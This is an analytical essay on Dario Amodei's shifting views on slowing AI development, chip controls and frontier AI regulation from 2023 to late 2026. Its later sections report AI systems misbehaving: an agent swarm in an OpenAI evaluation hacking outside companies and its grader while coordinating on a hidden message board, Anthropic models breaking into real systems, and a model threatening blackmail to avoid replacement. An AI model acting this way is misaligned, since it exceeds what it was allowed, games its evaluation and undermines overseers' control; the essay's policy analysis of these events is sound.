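| Authoritarian countries can't buy advanced chips or the machines that make them | One of the biggest things governments could do to gain time | No, since Washington was moving to allow H200 sales |
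| Or both sides agree to slow down, and can enforce the agreement | "Very hard" to achieve, with no meaningful enforcement mechanism | No |
| Companies in democracies restrain their own race | Something he and Hassabis could work out, or a job for industry standards and regulation | Barely, since only a few modest laws had passed |
| For much stronger government action, better evidence of imminent and concrete danger | A "decent chance" that this point would eventually come | Not yet |

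Either of the first two would have dealt with China. Amodei put nearly all his effort into chips because he thought an agreement was out of reach. Near the start of the essay, he wrote that he wanted better evidence before governments took stronger action, but he didn't say what evidence would be enough. His reasons were that regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires, and coerces people who doubt the risks and might turn out to be right.

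### Critics who wanted him to try

The sharpest objections came from people who share Amodei's fear of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, liked much of the essay and agreed with Amodei about export controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). But under the heading "Oh Well Back To Racing", he complained that the chief executive of the responsible company had described a path that might kill everyone, yet could see a way only to moderate it slightly. He also objected that Amodei hadn't discussed building the capacity to slow down or intervene later if necessary. Mowshowitz suspected that Amodei felt unable to talk about this in public, so he didn't treat the omission as much evidence of what Amodei believed.

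Mowshowitz broadly agreed with two other critics, Oliver Habryka and Daniel Kokotajlo, about Amodei's readiness to keep racing because others would. Habryka runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Lawfare describes Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher and the executive director of the AI Futures Project. His team has since written a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, showing what it would like governments to attempt. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which researchers solve alignment, governments spread the technology's power widely, and everyone keeps the process reversible.

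A scenario that lays out the steps to such a deal partly answers Amodei, who says he can't see how one could happen, because he can then say which step he thinks would fail. It can't prove that China or the United States would sign.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case against the claim that no deal is enforceable. He thinks the most useful agreements to slow AI at a critical time would be substantially harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, but still possible. Others would be very easy to check, such as an agreement that each side destroy a large fraction of its computing power. Greenblatt didn't expect governments to have the political will for this, but said a reasonable American government would pursue it strongly.

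Amodei's estimates from early 2025 suggest that even a simple cap on compute could slow AI progress substantially. They imply that effective training power was growing roughly fortyfold a year. If a treaty froze the compute used to train each model, only the fourfold yearly gain from efficiency would remain. Matching one year of the earlier growth would then take about 2.7 years, so AI that was one to two years away would be roughly two and a half to five years away. The upper end of that estimate reaches the bottom of the range Amodei wished for at Davos. The estimate is rough, because AI might speed up the search for more efficient methods, while a shortage of chips for experiments might slow it down.

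Greenblatt also doubted that the buffer would work as Amodei described. He wrote that capable adversaries could easily steal an AI company's model, and that having more chips doesn't guarantee a lead if they do. If security were good enough, he would have democracies use only as much compute as their rivals to make AI more capable, and put the rest into safety. A country with ten times its rival's compute could then devote nine-tenths of it to safety research. He warned that this might not gain much calendar time once AI was automating AI research, because progress would be so fast.

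He put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considered an optimistic case for the company, he thought the chance would be perhaps 20%. He thought a lead of two or three years, used well for safety, would reduce it substantially further. These are personal estimates that nobody can check, but they show why he and Amodei could agree about the value of a buffer and disagree about whether the likely one was acceptable. Greenblatt and Mowshowitz both thought the essay focused too much on AI at the level of a "country of geniuses", because they expected such a country to quickly build something far more capable. If they are right, a few months of care at that stage would improve safety less than Amodei supposed.

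### Whether saying it makes it so

Amodei begins the essay by rejecting "doomerism", which he defines partly as the belief that disaster is inevitable. He calls this belief false and self-fulfilling. His critics could say the same about his view of a slowdown. Mowshowitz accused him of narrowing the actions people would consider. Greenblatt objected to how Amodei talked about authoritarian countries, because Amodei seemed to recommend using overwhelming power against them instead of offering them a deal. Greenblatt thought this would encourage them to race harder and make a mutually beneficial deal less likely.

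How much such talk matters depends on what the two governments want. Suppose, with invented scores, that each government values both slowing down at 10, racing alone at 7, both racing at 4, and slowing down alone at 0. Racing alone scores below a joint slowdown because the government that races gets ahead but may still lose control of its AI. Each government should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that the other will. A leading American executive who calls a slowdown untenable could do real harm in this case, since officials in both capitals might lower their estimates of that chance and decide to race.

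If racing alone is worth 12 instead, each government does better by racing whatever it expects from the other, and only inspections and penalties, not optimistic speeches, could change that. Amodei's emphasis on the "incredible economic and military value" of AI suggests that he had this second case in mind. Critics who think nobody yet knows how to control powerful AI are closer to the first case, because they see little value in building it alone. So people disagree about what is feasible partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

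Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common assumption that coordination to limit AI risk is infeasible. She accepts that an ordinary person would face obstacles, but points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race say that AI is a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Her point applies mainly to coordination among companies, where a few leaders have great influence and could at least say jointly what they would stop doing if the others stopped too. Amodei and Hassabis came close to that at Davos, when each told the same audience that he would like more time. Her point does less to answer Amodei's worry about China.

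Some of the critics also thought he had changed his standard of evidence. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, contrasts the essay with Anthropic's position in 2023, when the company said it should always act as if alignment might be extremely hard unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before supporting much more significant action. The two positions only partly conflict, because the 2023 passage was about how Anthropic should behave and the 2026 one is mostly about what governments should impose on everybody. Asking for more proof before coercing others is reasonable. But Anthropic also decides how fast to build its own models, and under its 2023 rule, those who say it is safe to continue bear the burden of proof for that decision.

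Mowshowitz also disputed the history behind the warning about doomerism. Amodei says sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable by calling for extreme measures without enough evidence. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated campaign by powerful economic interests, although he also thinks the 2023 pause letter was a mistake. The disagreement matters because Amodei draws a lesson from this history. Asking for less is sensible if excessive demands caused the backlash, but it gains little if companies would have opposed any restraint that cost them money.

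### The best case for his position

Amodei could reply that he had put the options in the right order. The United States can stop selling chips without another country's agreement and reverse the decision if it turns out badly. A mutual slowdown requires agreement between two governments that distrust each other. It also requires a way to catch cheating, and neither government had accepted one. If democracies slowed down first and negotiated afterwards, they could lose their lead and get nothing in return. Chip controls would lengthen that lead, and a country that is well ahead has more to offer in a negotiation. On this view, denying chips to China is a step towards a deal as well as a substitute for one. Amodei didn't present it that way in January, but his plan was consistent with it.

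He could add that he never said a slowdown would be bad, and never said his view was final. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, and he called for the industry to slow down that September. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* considers similar explanations for his vagueness about later plans. He might have wanted to ask for things that were too radical for the politics of the moment, and been waiting for clearer evidence. Or he might have thought a detailed plan was of little use because so much would depend on the situation at the time. A chief executive who demands the impossible may also lose the influence he needs to win smaller changes.

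This is a good defence of not proposing a global pause in January 2026. It doesn't justify the phrase "fundamentally untenable", because political obstacles change with governments and with evidence, as Amodei expected. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim finds the same imprecision in Amodei's case for modest regulation. Amodei sometimes argues that limited rules are wise, given how little anyone knows, and sometimes that they are all that politics allows. Hashim writes that switching between these arguments lets Amodei discuss what can happen and avoid the question of what should. Greenblatt also wished that Amodei would separate what a reasonable government ought to do from what he expected this one to do.

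The defence also leaves Mowshowitz's complaint about capacity largely unanswered. Developing ways to count chips, monitor data centres and confirm that a training run has stopped would not have required anyone to slow down in 2026, and it would have helped supply the enforcement mechanism that Amodei said was missing. Amodei estimated that powerful AI might be one to two years away, and if he was right, this work needed to start early. Hashim points out that almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and California's adoption of a fairly light transparency law in September 2025. A government that waited for clear proof of danger before working on inspections could easily have reason to slow down before it was able to check whether China was doing the same.

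## What he asked of Congress, from 2023 to October 2026

A law can slow every American developer at once, so none of them falls behind the others by slowing down. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that only legislation would deal with careless AI companies. He has changed his position several times on how much that legislation should require, sometimes asking for less than he had before.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

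On 25 July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee on how to regulate AI. The other witnesses were two of the letter's signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), Amodei spoke about biased AI systems in the short term and risks to humanity in the longer term. He was most specific about biological weapons. Some steps in making one require knowledge that people can't find in textbooks or through a search engine. The models of 2023 could supply a little of it, unreliably, and he thought models two to three years later might supply all of it.

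Amodei recommended that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the servers that store finished models. He also recommended testing the most powerful models and funding research into how to test them, because the science was so young. He compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, and said that new models should have to pass safety tests, some of them run by outsiders, before the public could use them. This is close to what he proposed in June 2026, though he asked for much less in between.

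### Two years of asking for transparency

The first serious attempt at a binding law was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Amodei gave his account of it in a post on X in December 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) includes the full post in Chinese. He had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it, and all of them hated it. Anthropic was then too small to count. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the text, drafted alternative versions and wrote most of a letter proposing amendments. An investor sent him what he describes as mafia-style threats to make Anthropic oppose the bill. The company gave the amended bill cautious support and Amodei telephoned the governor, but the governor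 vetoed it.

Amodei thinks that safety advocates asked for too much and so helped create the coalition that fought regulation in 2025 and 2026. The veto fits his claim that the original bill had no chance. But the softened bill failed too, so the episode is weak evidence that advocates achieve more by asking for less.

In June 2025 a budget bill backed by President Trump contained a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times article on 5 June and urged Congress to write transparency rules instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. He began by describing a test in which Anthropic's newest model, placed in a fictional office, threatened to reveal a man's affair to stop him from replacing it. He argued that ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world in two, and that a freeze without a federal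 law would leave nobody able to act. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

Anthropic then published its own transparency proposal. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, a developer would have to post its safety plan on its website and summarise its tests and precautions whenever it released a model. It could black out trade secrets if it explained why. Attorneys general could seek penalties for false or misleading statements about whether a company had followed its plan, so a company with a poor plan could have obeyed the law by being honest about it.

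This still had some value, because companies tend to weaken their published promises under competition. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the transparency law that California passed in September 2025, it warned that without such a law developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety work and disclosure. Anthropic already published this kind of information, so the law required little change from it and held its rivals to the same standard. Amodei says in his December post that Anthropic had drafted something stronger, and that the bill's author had to compromise until a second large company would at least stay neutral. He regarded SB 53 as a start, and says it made stronger bills possible in other states, above all Illinois.

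### *Policy on the AI Exponential*

On 10 June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond transparency. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei took this as proof that AI now mattered to national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after.

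He wanted Congress to treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. The proposal has five parts:

- A qualified third party tests every model above a set amount of training compute. It looks for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government can block or deter the deployment of a model if it finds the risk unacceptable in light of that assessment. It can use this power only for those four dangers, and the law has to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
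- Either a government agency does the testing, or private organisations do it under government authorisation and inspection.
- Developers protect their models against theft, attack their own defences regularly to find weaknesses, and work with the government against major attackers.
- Developers promptly report safety incidents that involve any of the four dangers.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the accompanying Advanced AI Framework, would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training in 2022 at about twice that many operations, so the compute threshold would cover every frontier model of 2026. The financial threshold would exempt small firms. Fines would depend on a company's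 worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

The comparison with aviation is loose, because an aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before its new airliner can carry passengers. Amodei wrote of releases being "blocked or reversed", which implies that some models would reach the public first, and Anthropic suggested that lawmakers might begin with lighter rules. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds partly answer that charge because they exempt start-ups, but a well-funded newcomer would still have to build a compliance department, which Anthropic already has.

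Amodei added that AI might soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that can be made into weapons, threatening humanity as well as public safety. Governments might then need much harsher measures. He didn't specify them, and thought they would be as hard to design in 2026 as his current proposals would have been in 2024.

### Why he had not asked sooner

Amodei gives two reasons for the delay. The first is political. Few policymakers saw a need for more than a hands-off approach, because AI resembled a consumer app to anyone who looked only at what it could do in 2023 or 2024. The second is that nobody knew what form the risks would take. Regulators often lack the information to weigh costs and benefits, and a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He cites Anthropic's experience with its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling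 Policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, the ones that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks weren't on the list. Amending a law is much harder than rewriting a company policy. Transparency would first provide evidence that Congress could later use to write precise rules.

The events of 2026 support him on the second point. In 2023 he had warned senators mainly about biological weapons, but the danger that finally moved Washington was hacking. A law that prescribed detailed biology tests might have missed it. But he had also told the senators that models should pass safety tests before release, so he can't have thought the idea premature in every form. Congress could have set up a testing body in 2023 and let it choose the tests as it learned.

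The delay was also a problem on his own timeline. He wrote in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to act, and that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for "only a year or two longer". A bill that took two years would become law in mid-2028, at the end of that range. He admitted that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

### A coalition with rules of its own

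In the essay, he also revised the entente, his 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies. He now described a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, and compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Coalition members would share chips as well as deny them to adversaries, and he wanted the pending chip bills passed as a first step. Members would also produce drones and cyberdefences together and help one another deal with job losses.

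Two features were new, or at least newly explicit. Members would coordinate their safety rules, so that companies could meet compatible standards everywhere and regulators could learn from one another, and every member would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei also revived his 2024 offer to share AI's benefits with countries that were not natural allies, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join. Until China joined, the safety rules would not apply to the coalition's main rival, so stricter rules would make his plan depend more on effective chip controls.

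### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft was also weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June.

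| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified, under standards set by government and industry | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |
| Grounds for blocking | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
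| State AI safety laws | Stand unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework | Give way on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force.

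Safety advocates objected first to the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors without licences would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer that chooses and pays its auditor has reason to prefer a lenient one, but the auditor has reason to be strict if the government can withdraw its licence. DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes a House draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the director of a federal AI standards centre would license the evaluators. The full text of the June framework, published by Anthropic (2026), also named evaluator licensing as a job Congress might take over from the states.

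The rules on blocking drew the angriest response. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The word "imminent" could also keep a court from blocking a dangerous model. Suppose evaluators see a 2% chance that a model will help somebody kill 10,000 people within the next few years. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that the harm isn't imminent and refuse the order.

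Overriding state law made these weaknesses worse. Hashim reports that the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In Calvin's view, this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules, and Amodei had just explained in an essay how slowly Congress moves. His earlier objection to fixed requirements is a good argument for a regulator that can change them, but the draft didn't provide one.

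Some of the criticism is not specific to Anthropic. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act would override most of the same state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had already found the Great American AI Act harmful on balance because of its sweeping treatment of state law, though it considered the act the best federal framework yet proposed. Hashim also preferred Anthropic's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state law only with a statute at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and a bill with self-certified evaluators did not meet that standard.

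### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He said the text put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out things Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised only more discussion of the blocking power. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and to apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever used the power.

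Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected the comparison with workplaces because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He wrote that the government could already do this in practice and had done so with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but by improvised means that damaged relations with allies. He argued that a formal power with a quick right of appeal would be better for everyone, including the developer.

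Amodei took responsibility in his December post. He said that the company shouldn't have made the text look like a complete bill, and that the draft's override of state law was too broad. He said he hadn't read it because he didn't regard it as a major push to pass a law. That is believable from someone who had studied SB 1047 line by line, but congressional offices still took the draft as Anthropic's opinion of what the law should say.

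He still defended the courts. He argued that an agency with a blanket power to block releases never has to follow a disciplined procedure, and may approve more releases than an agency that must justify itself to a judge. His own June essay contains a counterexample, the US drug regulator, which can keep a medicine off the market without asking a court. He complains there that it works from pessimistic assumptions and takes seven or eight years. The Pentagon dispute is the better argument for involving judges. A Californian court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, which gave the company good reason to fear an official who could stop its products at will. But a prompt appeal after a block would also protect the company from such an official, without exposing the public to the model in the meantime.

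### Which measures would slow development

Most of what Amodei requested between 2023 and October 2026 would make AI development easier to inspect without slowing it. Published safety plans, test results, incident reports and outside evaluations show what a company is doing. They take staff time, and an embarrassing result might persuade a company to wait, but none of them requires it to.

Compulsory testing before release would delay models without necessarily slowing progress. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and testing takes one month. Customers get each model a month late, but they still get four a year, because the company trains the next model while evaluators test the last one. The lag between finishing a model and releasing it grows by a month, then stays constant.

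The power to block a release is the only measure in the June proposal that would really slow AI development. A developer earns nothing from customers on a blocked model, which leaves it less money for chips, and the threat of a block gives it a reason to finish its safety work early. The October draft kept this power but made it so hard to use that developers could mostly have ignored it. Chip controls, which Amodei has requested since 2023, slow development in China rather than in the United States.

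Even a strong power to block releases would not stop recursive self-improvement, the process that worries Amodei most, because engineers can use an unreleased model inside the company to help build its successor. The June proposal made automated AI research a reason to block a model's release, but its developer could still have used it internally. The October draft covered "use" as well as release, so a court might in theory have restricted internal work if the Commerce Department could prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei did not propose a limit on internal use until November, as part of a waiting period.

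## September 2026, the call to slow the whole industry

On 12 September 2026, five weeks before Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for far more than the draft contained. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. In January he had called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". Pacing, as he defines it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He didn't ask anyone to stop training models, and he expected progress to seem fast even with pacing.

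He repeated the message on television that weekend. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him calling that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". The full interview aired on 13 September, and the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying, "For too long the industry lied". According to the title of one clip, he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, which is surprising because he had spent two years forecasting powerful AI by about 2026 or 2027.

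### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. "Pacing the Frontier" said that society might need to gain time to deal with new risks, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. It said nobody yet had the technical or political tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

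In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz pointed out that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one, and he strongly endorsed it. In January he had complained that Amodei said nothing about building the capacity to slow down later, and Amodei had now signed a request to do exactly that.

Some signatories wanted to go further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive it. Less than seven weeks after signing the letter, Amodei agreed it was time to slow down. He gave two reasons.

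### Faster progress since the summer

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because models had become better at building the next generation of models. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He warned that, if left unchecked, this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results, and said companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

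In January Amodei had used the same feedback loop to argue for staying ahead, because it might give the leading country an advantage that nobody could overcome. The loop makes a lead more valuable, but it also makes the leader's own models more dangerous. Between January and September, he changed his mind about which effect was more urgent.

Outsiders could hardly check how much progress had sped up, because the newest models were still inside the companies. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, was most struck by the wide gap Amodei had revealed between the models customers can use and those running in the laboratories. The mathematical proofs OpenAI published in October fit Amodei's account and show how capable AI had become, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research on itself.

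### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

His other reason was an accident at a competitor, OpenAI. While OpenAI was evaluating its models' cybersecurity skills earlier that summer, a swarm of AI agents broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios describes this as an autonomous effort to score higher on the evaluation. Citing an investigation by METR, Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to the task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring it.

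OpenAI's supervision had failed as well. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months the models OpenAI was training had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the break-in. Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training in response, and Altman later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

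The damage was small and nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a swarm with similar motives and greater ability could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. That might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he expected the possible harm to keep growing if safeguards didn't improve.

This forecast covers March to September 2027, so nobody could check it by the end of 2026. There was good evidence that models were rapidly getting better at cyberattacks, but the forecast also assumes that developers won't make them much better behaved in the meantime and that defenders with better AI won't keep up. Amodei's forecasts about code had also tended to come true later than he said, if at all. Still, even a delay of a year or two would leave little time to prepare, and dismissing the forecast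 would do great harm if it proved right.

If the incident were only one company's carelessness, other developers could prevent a repeat without slowing progress, by isolating their test systems properly and watching their agents. Amodei does not think it was, because similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere. Anthropic had described four of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). A misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet during cybersecurity tests, and they had broken into real outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, which partly excuses them, but Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

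In these cases, companies failed to contain their models, and the models pursued a goal recklessly once they were loose. Better engineering fixes containment fairly quickly, but nobody had a dependable fix for the recklessness, and extra time would help with that. The incidents also came close to being the evidence of concrete and imminent danger that Amodei had said in January he was waiting for. He concluded that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

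### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei objected to the 2023 pause because he thought that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks this no longer applies, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what happens when developers don't. Researchers can now study a real case of a group of agents turning against its instructions instead of imagining one, change how they train the next model, and test whether the behaviour goes away.

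Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would also use the time to safeguard their models, and the public to decide how society should use AI. The public debate could begin before models became more capable, and so could work on the tools for slowing frontier development, which the signatories of the July letter complained still didn't exist.

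Gaining a year or two takes a much larger slowdown than the phrase suggests. If models are 12 months away from some critical level at the current speed, developers would have to halve their speed to gain one year and cut it to a third to gain two. If the critical level is only six months away, they would have to cut their speed to a third and a fifth, respectively. Amodei gave a timeline of six to 12 months for a swarm that could seize the internet. If he has that sort of ability in mind, he is asking for far more than the "slight moderation" he thought possible in January. If he means a later threshold, say two years away, developers could gain a year by working at two-thirds of their current speed.

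He also writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers this time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. The commercial claim is plausible, because companies that all slow down equally stay in the same order. The claim about America's lead is harder to believe. Anthropic had put that lead at "at least several months", and a year's delay would probably erase it if Chinese companies kept their pace. American companies could take the full year and keep the lead only if chip controls widened the gap, if Chinese progress turned out to depend heavily on copying American models, or if China slowed down as well. A delay as long as Amodei wants therefore seems to depend on coordination with authoritarian governments, the last step of his plan, which he thinks may be much harder to achieve than the others.

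Some people who share Amodei's worries think a year or two is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei wrote in September of greatly reducing the risk, which could still leave it large. For example, halving Greenblatt's 40% estimate of the chance of an AI takeover leaves a 20% chance.

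### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic made only one promise in the plan, which was to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same, and named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. Vonk reports that the evaluators would get a desk, an access badge and a laptop. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment.

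Most importantly, they would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. An evaluator who tests a completed model for a few weeks sees only how it behaves in those tests. Someone working inside OpenAI during the months when its models shared a message board would at least have had a chance of noticing the board.

Embedded evaluators also address a weakness in Anthropic's existing disclosures. Its reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) considered that sentence the most useful in the essay. Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, took it as an admission that even a long report may be incomplete.

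Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to limit how fast they improve their models, neither could see the other's internal work, and neither would want to show a rival its research. An evaluator with access to both could confirm that each was keeping the agreement without revealing its secrets to the other. This would remove one of the main obstacles to a slowdown among American companies, which had no such arrangement in 2023.

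In a clip from the same television interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"*, Amodei asked his rivals to join him, which one of them had already done.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". Reece remarked that Altman and Amodei don't agree on very much.

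Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk also repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day too. His agreement was the least surprising of the three, because he had said at Davos that he would like a slightly slower pace.

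Days before the responses, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and gone public with his fears about safety. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, and Altman had told his staff that the company was considering slowing down.

Altman's promise is one of the clearest examples so far of the Race to the Top. Anthropic announced a demanding safety practice, and within hours its closest American competitor said it would adopt it too. But agreeing in principle required little of all three men. Musk's post committed his company to nothing, and he had gone on building large models after signing the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. None of the replies limited how fast anyone would improve a model, so there was no reason yet to withdraw the prediction that Musk "would never slow down."

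### Karpf's objection

The most thorough attack on the plan came from Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors, and that banks listen to them because the government can impose ruinous fines. He argues that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the fines.

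He then asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much while sitting at the next desk with the same skills, they will sooner or later apply to work for Anthropic. Either way, he expects the company to end up with friendly inspectors. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's fraudulent accounts. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

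Karpf is right about the missing penalties, but he overstates how far Amodei wanted to rely on voluntary action. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. But when describing that step, he didn't say what would happen if an evaluator found a serious problem and the company carried on anyway.

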